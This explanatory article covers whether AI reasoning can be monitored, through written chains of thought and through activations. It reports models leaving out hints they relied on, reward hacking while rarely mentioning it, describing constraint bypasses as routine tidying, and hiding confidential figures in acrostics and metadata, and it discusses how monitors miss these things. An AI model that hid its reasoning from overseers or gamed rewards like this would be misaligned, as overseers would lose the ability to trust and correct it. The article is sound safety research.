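# Reading a Language Model's Activations When Its Written Reasoning Can No Longer Be Read

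## Written reasoning and the activations behind it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most of the strongest models are now reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and take that text back in as input. This text is called the chain of thought, or CoT. It is mostly in ordinary language, so developers can read it, or have a second model read it, for signs that the system is cheating on a task or planning something harmful. Safety staff have come to rely on this. But models can do more and more without writing anything down, and whatever they leave out of the text exists only as activations, the lists of numbers the network computes to produce each token. Methods for interpreting activations are newer and much less settled than those for reading prose.

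### One token through a transformer

Nearly all leading models share one architecture, the transformer. Gaperon, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token, according to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). Suppose it is given the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and, for simplicity, that every word is one token. The software looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a table that holds a learned list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. "Dallas" enters the network as the same 4,096 numbers in every sentence.

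The list then goes through the layers in order. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feedforward block, which works on one token at a time. Both add their output to the list instead of replacing it. In a simplified version of the notation that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use, with x(i, l) for the vector of token i after layer l:

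> m(i, l) = x(i, l−1) + Attention[x(1, l−1), …, x(i, l−1)]
>
> x(i, l) = m(i, l) + Feedforward[m(i, l)]

The attention block computes a weight for the current token and each earlier one, but not for later tokens. It uses these weights to sum transformed copies of the tokens' vectors, then adds the result to the current token's vector. The feedforward block multiplies the vector by a learned matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix.

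Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and at any layer it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding the negative. Because attention copies information between tokens, a token's vector soon holds a lot of information unrelated to that token. Halfway through the network, the vector for "is" may carry more information about Dallas and capitals than about the verb.

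After the last layer, a final matrix (the unembedding) turns the vector of the last token into a score z for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

> p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

"Austin" might get a probability of 0.9 and "Houston" 0.03. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next one. The reader sees only one new word, but the residual stream takes on a little more than a million values over the eight words of this prompt (8 × 32 × 4,096).

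### Why hard problems end up in the text

In the formulas above, layer l takes its input only from layer l−1, at the same token or at earlier ones. This restriction, which matters a great deal for oversight, means that information can move up through the layers and across to later tokens, but never down. If the network works something out at layer 20 while processing one token, layer 21 can use it at the next token, but layer 3 cannot.

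Information from a model's later layers can return to the first layer only through the sampled token, which the software embeds and feeds back in. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, one token carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold about 65,000 bits.

The number of layers limits how many steps the network can take in sequence between one written token and the next. Many problems need a long sequence of steps, each using the result of the one before. For example, someone following a ball under five cups through a hundred swaps has to know where it is after swap 40 before working out swap 41. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made this limit precise in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without a chain of thought, a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in a class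 called AC⁰, roughly those that a logic circuit of fixed depth can handle however long the input grows. With T written steps, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can.

They also trained small transformers on four tasks. One, modular addition, is easy to do in parallel. Complexity theorists believe the other three are serial: composing permutations (as in the cups example), repeated squaring, and evaluating a logic circuit. On these serial tasks, models with a chain of thought needed only a small number of layers to succeed, while models without one needed many layers or failed altogether.

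How much a chain of thought helps also depends on its length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a chain adds little power if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but adds real power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input length. These results are theoretical and describe what happens as inputs get longer, and some depend on unproven conjectures in complexity theory. They do not show when a particular commercial model has to start writing out its reasoning.

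*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts the elementary operations on the longest path through a network that passes no human-readable point, such as a written token. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the count is at most 4,490 in the smallest and 11,662 in the largest. These are upper bounds on what the architecture allows, and they don't count reasoning steps, since each operation is something like adding two numbers. The depth comes mainly from the number of layers. Each extra layer adds a substantial number of operations, whereas doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to the smallest model's total.

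Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, applied a close variant of this measure to a range of open models. Depth mostly followed the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Developers got longer reasoning by letting models write more, which is a large part of why there is so much text to read. Other designs, such as recurrent depth, would loosen the cap on depth. Recurrent depth runs the same layers several times per token. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, discusses a press report that OpenAI used it in GPT-6 Astra.

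### What the text gives an overseer

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a joint position paper, makes the best-known case for reading a model's written reasoning. Its 41 authors included researchers from the rival companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as staff of the UK AI Security Institute and several independent safety groups. In the subtitle, they described the chain of thought as "a new and fragile opportunity".

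The opportunity depends on two facts. First, people can understand the text, because a model learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing before any reasoning training and tends to keep using words roughly as people do. This isn't guaranteed, since a model could in principle attach private meanings to its tokens, and training could push it that way. Second, as just described, the text is the model's working memory on a hard enough problem. A justification written after the model has reached its answer can contain anything, but notes the model needs to reach the answer are much harder to fake without making the answer worse.

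Korbak and colleagues also note that developers typically reward reasoning models for their final answers and mostly leave the steps in between ungraded. Those steps can therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. Models caught exploiting flaws in their tests have written phrases like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Researchers have also used this written reasoning to find broken evaluations and to notice when a model appears to recognise that it is being tested.

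How far a monitor can rely on written reasoning depends on the task. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the *necessity* to reason in writing from the *propensity* to do so. On an easy task, a model may write out its reasoning only because it usually does. A monitor will catch some misbehaviour that way, but a clean transcript is weak evidence of good behaviour, since the model could have misbehaved without writing its reasoning down. On a hard task, the model has to write out some of its reasoning.

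A model that writes out some of its reasoning may still leave out the part that matters. The written steps could all be harmless while the incriminating one, if it is short, takes place in the activations. A model that answers "Austin" to the Dallas prompt has used Texas as an intermediate step, even though the word "Texas" appears nowhere in its output. Nothing in the architecture requires a decision to deceive someone to take more steps than that. The authors think many of the most serious harms need difficult reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they expect exceptions as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes work.

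As for the fragility, they describe four ways to lose the text:

- Much more training on outcomes alone could let the writing drift away from readable language.
- Grading the reasoning directly, for instance to make it shorter or less offensive, could teach a model to write reasoning that looks right and no longer reflects how it reached its answer.
- Pressure can leak in even when nobody grades the reasoning, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer.
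- New architectures could let a model reason at length in its internal vectors and write down none of it.

They advised developers to measure monitorability (how well an overseer can identify a given property of the model's behaviour from what the overseer can observe), publish the results, and weigh them in decisions about training and release, even if that meant returning to an earlier version of a model. They wanted this monitoring to add to other safety work, not replace it.

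The argument soon became mainstream. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that technical and commercial pressures could end the opportunity to monitor models through their written reasoning. By October, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treated this loss as partly under way, because recent gains in what models can do without a chain of thought had already cast doubt on the method's future. More hopefully, the paper's main result is that developers can improve monitorability by training for it, though it is unsettled whether the gains survive further training.

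Monitoring a model's written reasoning can fail in three ways. The text may lack the information an overseer needs, it may contain the information in a form nobody can follow, or it may be clear but the monitor misreads it. A better monitor helps with the third problem and perhaps the second. Neither a better monitor nor clearer prose helps with the first, because the missing information, if it exists anywhere, is in the activations.

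### Detecting, describing, explaining

An activation, to be exact, is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token while processing an input. In Gaperon's residual stream that means 4,096 numbers, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A *direction* in that space is a fixed list of 4,096 weights, v. To find how far an activation h lies along it, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up:

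> score = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆

A *feature* is a direction that corresponds to a recognisable concept. The score is high when the concept is present and near zero otherwise. Features seldom match single entries in the list, partly because networks represent more concepts than the list has numbers, which is known as superposition.

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies all this. Elhage and colleagues compare it to reverse-engineering a compiled program into readable source code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical test, by which we understand a network's decisions if we know enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal.

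"Reading a model's mind" covers at least three activities, though people often speak of it as one. The Dallas prompt shows how much they differ. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses a question of this kind as an example in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Inside the model, a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" triggers "Austin".

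**Detecting one property** means checking whether a chosen concept, such as "Texas", is active. Somebody picks the concept beforehand, finds a direction in the activations that tracks it, and gets a score. This takes little enough compute to run on every token, so it is the natural choice for an alarm. It can't detect a concept that nobody thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that such detectors find correlations, so a "Texas" detector might be responding to cowboys and oil instead.

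An auditor who suspects that something is wrong with a model, without knowing what, needs an open-ended description of what an activation holds, such as "Texas, and a request for its capital". But an activation is only one moment in a longer process. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that any single node in a computation is a snapshot of part of the state, which is far from an account of the algorithm. Even an accurate description may include information that the network never goes on to use.

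**Explaining how a computation works** means showing how the model got from "Dallas" to "Austin". Sharkey and colleagues break the work into three steps: take the network apart, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. If "Texas" is the middle step, replacing it with "California" should change the answer to "Sacramento". Unlike a score or a description alone, an explanation that passes such tests gives some indication of how the model will handle prompts nobody has tried. Explaining also takes by far more work than scoring or describing. Elhage and colleagues began with toy models of one or two layers and no feedforward blocks, when GPT-3 had 96 layers. In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that researchers had traced only a small number of such circuits, by hand, out of the millions he expected a model to contain.

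Success at one of these is easy to mistake for success at another. A detector that flags deception with high accuracy doesn't show how the deception works, and a circuit traced for one prompt can't serve as an alarm. Even together, the three don't yet match what a readable chain of thought provides with almost no extra work. *What is neuralese?*, a forum post written when the news about Astra broke, compares the choice between reading text and reading activations to vetting someone for a sensitive job: an interview is imperfect, but no employer would give it up for a brain scan that might one day reveal intent. That is a good reason to keep the text readable for as long as possible. It is not much help once a model has stopped writing down the important part of its reasoning, because the overseer then has to learn what the model is computing from its activations.

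## Measuring how much the written reasoning still shows

Before reading a model's activations, an overseer has to work out what information the written reasoning no longer provides. Written reasoning can become less informative in four ways, and each creates a different task for whoever reads the activations.

The mildest problem is omission, where the model writes clear prose but leaves out something that influenced its answer, such as a hint in the prompt. People usually have a word for the missing item, and the surrounding text narrows down where to look. If the overseer can guess the concept, checking whether it was active and whether it affected the answer is fairly tractable.

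Written reasoning can also drift into private shorthand. The text still contains the reasoning, and the model still depends on it, but words have dropped out or taken on meanings that outside readers don't know. An overseer would use activations to interpret an odd phrase by finding out what the network computes when it processes it.

A model could also encode its written reasoning, either in an obvious cipher or hidden inside innocent-looking prose (steganography). The model has to decode this text to use it, so the plain content may appear in its activations. Researchers have used activations to recover reasoning written in a simple letter-substitution cipher.

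Lastly, the reasoning may happen entirely in vectors. A model may solve a problem in one pass through its layers or, in experimental designs such as Coconut and CODI, feed vectors instead of words from one reasoning step into the next. This is the hardest case for activation reading because the overseer has to recover the whole sequence of steps with no text to check it against, and the intermediate results may not correspond to any word.

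These cases overlap, since omission and reasoning in vectors differ largely in how much reasoning the transcript leaves out. Anyone can see shorthand or a crude cipher by looking at the transcript, but omission, hidden codes and silent computation can leave it looking normal, and finding them takes an experiment.

### The hint experiments of 2025

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known experiment on omission. The researchers gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and another was a message implying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had very probably used the hint, so the researchers checked whether the model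 mentioned the hint in its chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

They also trained models in six environments, each with a flaw that let the models earn reward for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it in their written reasoning in fewer than 2% of cases.

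Both models are long out of date, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. Hints are also easy to leave out of written reasoning. A hint is one short fact, and using it takes no long calculation, so the models didn't need to write it down. The results therefore measure what Korbak and colleagues call propensity, and they provide little evidence about plans with many dependent steps.

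### Three things to measure

The hint experiments tested *faithfulness*, meaning whether the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure monitorability instead. They argue that overseers can mostly do without faithfulness, because a monitor rarely needs a complete account of how the model reached its answer.

Their tests come in three types. In an intervention test, the researchers change something in the model's environment, such as by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can detect that the change affected the answer. In a process test, they use problems with few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that can be solved only with certain theorems, and check whether the monitor can identify which steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, they measure a property of the output directly, such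 as whether the code cheats its tests, and check whether the monitor can predict it.

The score combines two rates:

> g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and correctly clears 80% of the harmless ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that guesses by coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The score depends on both the model and its monitor, so a better monitor can raise it even when the text is no more informative. Intervention tests are also noisy, because some answers change by chance regardless of the hint. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues released most of their datasets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, along with a filter for cases where noise dominates.

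With this suite, Guan and colleagues found that frontier models are "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable". Monitoring the chain of thought worked better than monitoring actions alone, and longer chains were typically easier to monitor.

The other two measures are proxies. One is no-CoT capability, which is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) expresses it as a time horizon on competition maths, which is roughly how long a person would need to solve the problems that the model gets right half the time when it must answer immediately. A model with a longer horizon can do more kinds of work, including harmful work, without writing any reasoning.

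CoT controllability is how well a model can shape its chain of thought on request. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced a suite of over 13,000 tasks to measure it. Each task pairs a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain keywords. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction. Of the 13 models tested, no frontier model scored above 15.4%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it.

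That was reassuring, because a model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase probably can't disguise a plan. But obeying a formatting rule is only a proxy for hiding something, and the suite covers only a few types of control. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of forum posts, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its chain of thought, which went unnoticed at its release because the suite didn't exist yet.

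### GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol

Six months later the reassuring result was out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on September 3, compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and states plainly that monitorability has decreased. Both proxies rose sharply:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No-CoT time horizon on competition maths (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
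| Controllability, chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability (UK AISI) | 48% | 93% |

Short chains of reasoning are easier to control, and Astra writes shorter ones, so the OpenAI row compares chains of similar length. The figure in that row was 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, an earlier model. When OpenAI told Astra to alternate capital and lowercase letters throughout its reasoning on a physics problem, Astra did so from the first word and still got the answer right.

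The time horizon grew more than eightfold. UK AISI had limited time for testing and warned that the estimate may be too high if some of the problems had leaked into Astra's training data. But OpenAI's own tests also showed that Astra could do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models with written reasoning switched off. These included tasks where the model must answer immediately with a number, so it can't write its working in the answer instead. OpenAI does not currently plan to let customers switch off written reasoning in this way.

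OpenAI tested whether these abilities make the text less useful when nobody is pushing the model to hide anything. It ran the Guan suite on both models, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. The monitor saw the chain of thought alone, the actions alone, or everything. It did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths when it saw only the chain of thought, and generally did worse on Astra when it saw everything.

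Most of the gap arises because Astra's chains are shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and because they frequently omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. At medium reasoning effort, where Astra writes much less than Sol, it scored lower on almost every test. The gap largely closed on several tests when Astra wrote at length.

Two intervention tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions involving a patient's opinion, still showed a gap even among long chains. The planted change shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning on grounds that looked independent of the change. The 2025 hint experiments showed the same pattern, and longer reasoning doesn't seem to prevent it.

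On coding tasks with no honest solution, Astra's wording was vaguer than Sol's. Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described the same workaround as ordinary tidying of the code into modules. OpenAI doesn't think this is necessarily deliberate, but a monitor that searches for words like "bypass" will miss it either way.

Astra scored higher than Sol when the monitor saw only actions, but in one test this was because Astra was worse at hiding confidential figures in a conference write-up. Sol hid the same figures with subtle methods such as acrostics and image metadata, while Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments in the page's code. On two other tests the improvement was real, since Astra's final answers more often cited the planted information it had used.

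UK AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than Sol or GPT-5.5. Readers can generally follow it, but it contains more unclear phrases, some of which would probably make sense to someone who knew the context. Preliminary evidence suggests that the reasoning gets harder to read in later turns of a long task. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text.

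Astra still writes out much of its reasoning, and most of what it writes is readable. But it can now do more without writing, and it more often writes too little to be useful. For someone planning to read its activations, the most pressing job is finding short omitted facts and calculations that fit within a single pass. They don't yet need to read long chains of private vectors.

Astra is a large jump in one developer's line of models, but the trend is wider. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which draws on UK AISI's pre-release testing of frontier models, reports that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

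### What moves the measures

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI studied how four parts of a model's development affect the two proxies. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks, can increase controllability, as can training on data that other models generated. The researchers call the proxies imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

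The pretraining result may be the most awkward for developers. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and the usual measure of how well it has learned is log-perplexity on text it hasn't seen:

> log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

A lower log-perplexity is better, because it means the model gave higher probabilities to the tokens that came next. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed the measure as a common yardstick for AI progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published the company's figures. Cotra, Denain and colleagues (2026) fitted two straight lines to those figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity on a sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If these are natural logarithms, the typical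 probability given to the correct next token grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) argues that if lower perplexity brings more no-CoT capability, that capability should now be rising unusually fast, without anyone having decided to make models less transparent. draganover asks every frontier lab to publish the relationship between perplexity and no-CoT capability for its own models, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing a move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring.

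It is somewhat uncertain how sharp the acceleration was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that the held-out sample is small and that the figures may not correct for a change OpenAI made with GPT-4o in how it splits text into tokens. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and progress before 2026 would look slower than it was. That could exaggerate the contrast between the two periods, but it wouldn't explain the steep fall since then.

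The evidence on reinforcement learning conflicts. In the March study, OpenAI found that more reinforcement learning made models worse at controlling their reasoning. One small open model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during training. But Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, along with its no-CoT capability, and in September OpenAI was still investigating why. It was fairly confident that it had not directly graded the chain of thought to any significant extent, and quite confident that the architecture wasn't responsible. For now, a developer can't predict whether more reinforcement learning will raise or lower a model's controllability.

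The effect of grading the reasoning directly is clearer. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which the training process had access to the model's thoughts and could reward them. Signs of reward hacking (getting the reward without doing the task properly) rose by 26% in relative terms, while hacking-related words in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the text didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the thoughts, mentions stayed roughly constant. Because of that comparison, this is the best evidence here that a particular training choice causes omission, although it comes from a single small run.

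Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, examined reports that monitorability improves by itself early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They found that this happens only with some training data, and that diverse data matters a good deal. *Monitorability Is Trainable* adds a training stage to produce the improvement. The stage rewards chains of thought that make the model's own output easier to predict. It uses no monitor, so the model gets no practice at fooling one. Monitorability improved in all three models the researchers tested, whose reasoning they had made less monitorable in different ways, including by compressing it and by training against a monitor.

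### Recurrent depth and the dispute over Astra

Developers can also change the architecture. Most of the public argument about Astra has been about one such change, recurrent depth, in which some layers run more than once per token. If a 32-layer model runs 16 of its layers once and the other 16 three times, each token gets 16 + 3 × 16 = 64 layers' worth of processing, although the developer stores and trains only 32. Hashim explains that the attraction is commercial, since a smaller and cheaper model can do more.

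For an overseer, this works like a taller stack of layers, except that a developer can add loops without adding weights.

On September 1, 2026, *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used this technique in Astra. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded with a string of expletives. Pachocki replied that OpenAI cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought and that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". According to Hashim, Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Pachocki all co-wrote the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*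 that the position paper asked developers to report changes of this kind.

Pachocki's figure rules out the worst interpretation of the news, that the model can do all its reasoning without writing it down. GPT-4, released in 2023, couldn't get far on a hard problem without writing out steps. A model at most twice as deep still has the same kind of limit, so it has to write out its work on a task with thousands of dependent steps. The system card is consistent with this, since Astra writes chains of thought and monitors read the longer ones nearly as well as Sol's on most tests.

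It is a weaker answer to how much Astra can do silently. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't turn the ratio into a number of layers or loops. More importantly, depth limits how many steps fit into one pass but doesn't determine how much a model gets done in them. GPT-4's depth evidently left plenty of room for improvement, since Astra's no-CoT time horizon is more than eight times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, a far more recent model than GPT-4. Much of that gain probably comes from better pretraining, although nobody outside OpenAI can separate its effect from that of recurrence. If so, recurrence matters less than the alarm suggested. A modest depth figure is also less reassuring than Pachocki's reply made it sound, because an ordinary transformer with a very good base model could raise much the same concern.

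The figure also has no bearing on the worry about precedent. Some researchers think that no developer should trade away any monitorability for performance, because competitors will then feel free to go further. Hashim reports that they see even a small step as irreversible. OpenAI responds in the system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI does not state the limit there, but it lists activation monitoring among the alternatives under investigation.

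Outsiders would need more data to check any of this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, recommends that developers give third parties access to chains of thought and publish four indicators: how natural the text is, how faithful it is, how often monitors catch misbehaviour, and how much more often they catch it when they can read the reasoning. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none published all four. Access can also fail for mundane reasons. While testing Astra through the ordinary user interface, which provides summaries of the reasoning, UK AISI found that up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

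## Why activations are harder to read than text

When a model leaves the important step out of its text, anyone with access to the model can still record its activations, which are not encrypted. But activations are hard to read for several reasons. Engineering will probably remove some of these obstacles but not others, so they need to be considered separately.

### No shared code

People who read a chain of thought already know the language. "Texas" means much the same thing in every sentence and from every model. Activations have no shared vocabulary, and a single entry in the residual stream usually means nothing by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that nothing in the residual stream singles out its individual axes. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a network that gives the same answers with completely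 different activation values. Researchers therefore have to find the directions in the space that carry meaning.

Some directions may not match any concept that people use. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face). The network used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, rather than adding and carrying as people would. Researchers understood this only in retrospect.

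Superposition complicates the search, because when a network stores more features than its activations have dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand, with three features in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart. Call the features Texas, French and sarcasm:

> Texas = (1, 0)  French = (−0.5, 0.87)  sarcasm = (−0.5, −0.87)

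The network stores a combination of features by adding their directions. We can read a feature back by scoring the activation along that feature's direction and replacing any negative score with zero.

| Features present | Activation | Raw scores (Texas, French, sarcasm) | Final reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Texas and French | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
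| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the reading is perfect. When two are present, it picks out the right features but at half their strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel, and no method could distinguish the result from an activation with no features present. The scheme works well only if features are rare enough that few occur together.

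Real networks are messier than this. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) set out the idea using tiny networks. It found features arranged in pentagons and tetrahedra, but warned that the pattern was probably in part a quirk of the toy model. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that their overlap strengthens the signal. Someone who treats all overlap as noise would then filter out something the network uses.

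### The dispute over neurons

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. The classic evidence is that single neurons, the hidden units inside the feedforward blocks, often respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks most of these neurons start with one job and extend it to related inputs. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and later to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive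 or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job.

Two follow-up studies support parts of this. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. A judge model given the description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" to the output in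 both cases.

This is good news for interpretability, but it mostly concerns neurons, and many tools read the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) agrees with Goodfire about neurons but still expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where compression is much more necessary.

Even if every neuron had one clear job, a reader would have a great many neurons to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to stop its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

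### Ten million bits per token

The residual stream of a large model is also big. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer:

> 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 numbers per token

At 16 bits per number, the activations for one token take up about 10.5 million bits, while the written token takes up about 17. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens produces 6.6 billion of these numbers.

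The comparison makes the problem look worse than it is. Because layers only add to the residual stream, vectors from neighbouring layers largely repeat each other. Much of the numerical precision may also be irrelevant. If each of m numbers lies between −R and R, and the network can tell two values apart only when they differ by at least δ, Shi and colleagues give the limit as

> bits ≤ m × log₂(1 + 2R/δ)

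Suppose the network can distinguish only eight levels per number. One 8,192-number vector then holds at most 24,576 bits, down from 131,072.

In a sense, the activations also add no information to the weights and the text, because anyone who has both can recompute them. They do contain intermediate results that the network has already worked out. Anyone who knows geography can infer "Texas" from the Dallas prompt, but only the activations show that the network has inferred it. An overseer cares how many such results a vector holds. That number is hard to estimate but must be far smaller than the vector's raw size suggests.

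### No answer key

Interpretations of activations are hard to check because researchers have no ground truth to compare them with. People can check a monitor of written reasoning by reading the same text and seeing whether they agree with it. They can't do this when a tool reports that an activation represents "suspicion that this is a test". Researchers know what text went into the network and what came out, but neither shows what the network represented in between. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, lists this among the field's basic weaknesses.

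Different sets of directions can rebuild the same activations, so accurate rebuilding isn't enough to choose between them. Shi and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into features. They found that versions whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

The missing answer key also makes it hard to train a model to read activations. *Latent reasoning oracles research notes*, an informal write-up, describes an attempt to train a model to answer questions about the vectors that a small latent reasoning model passed between steps, instead of words, as it solved school maths problems. Labelling examples would have required someone to understand the vectors already, so the experimenter trained the reader on substitute tasks, such as predicting the final answer.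 The reader's descriptions were "mostly coherent but wrong". When asked what the model was thinking about, the reader gave the final answer, 72, as one of the substitute tasks had trained it to do.

That was one small experiment, and better training tasks might have helped. But substitutes can fail in ways that matter for safety. Suppose a developer trains a reader to recover the prompt from the activations. A model that intends to write secure code and one that intends to sabotage it could both have received the prompt "Please write secure code". The reader could recover the prompt correctly from both models without showing an overseer which one intends sabotage.

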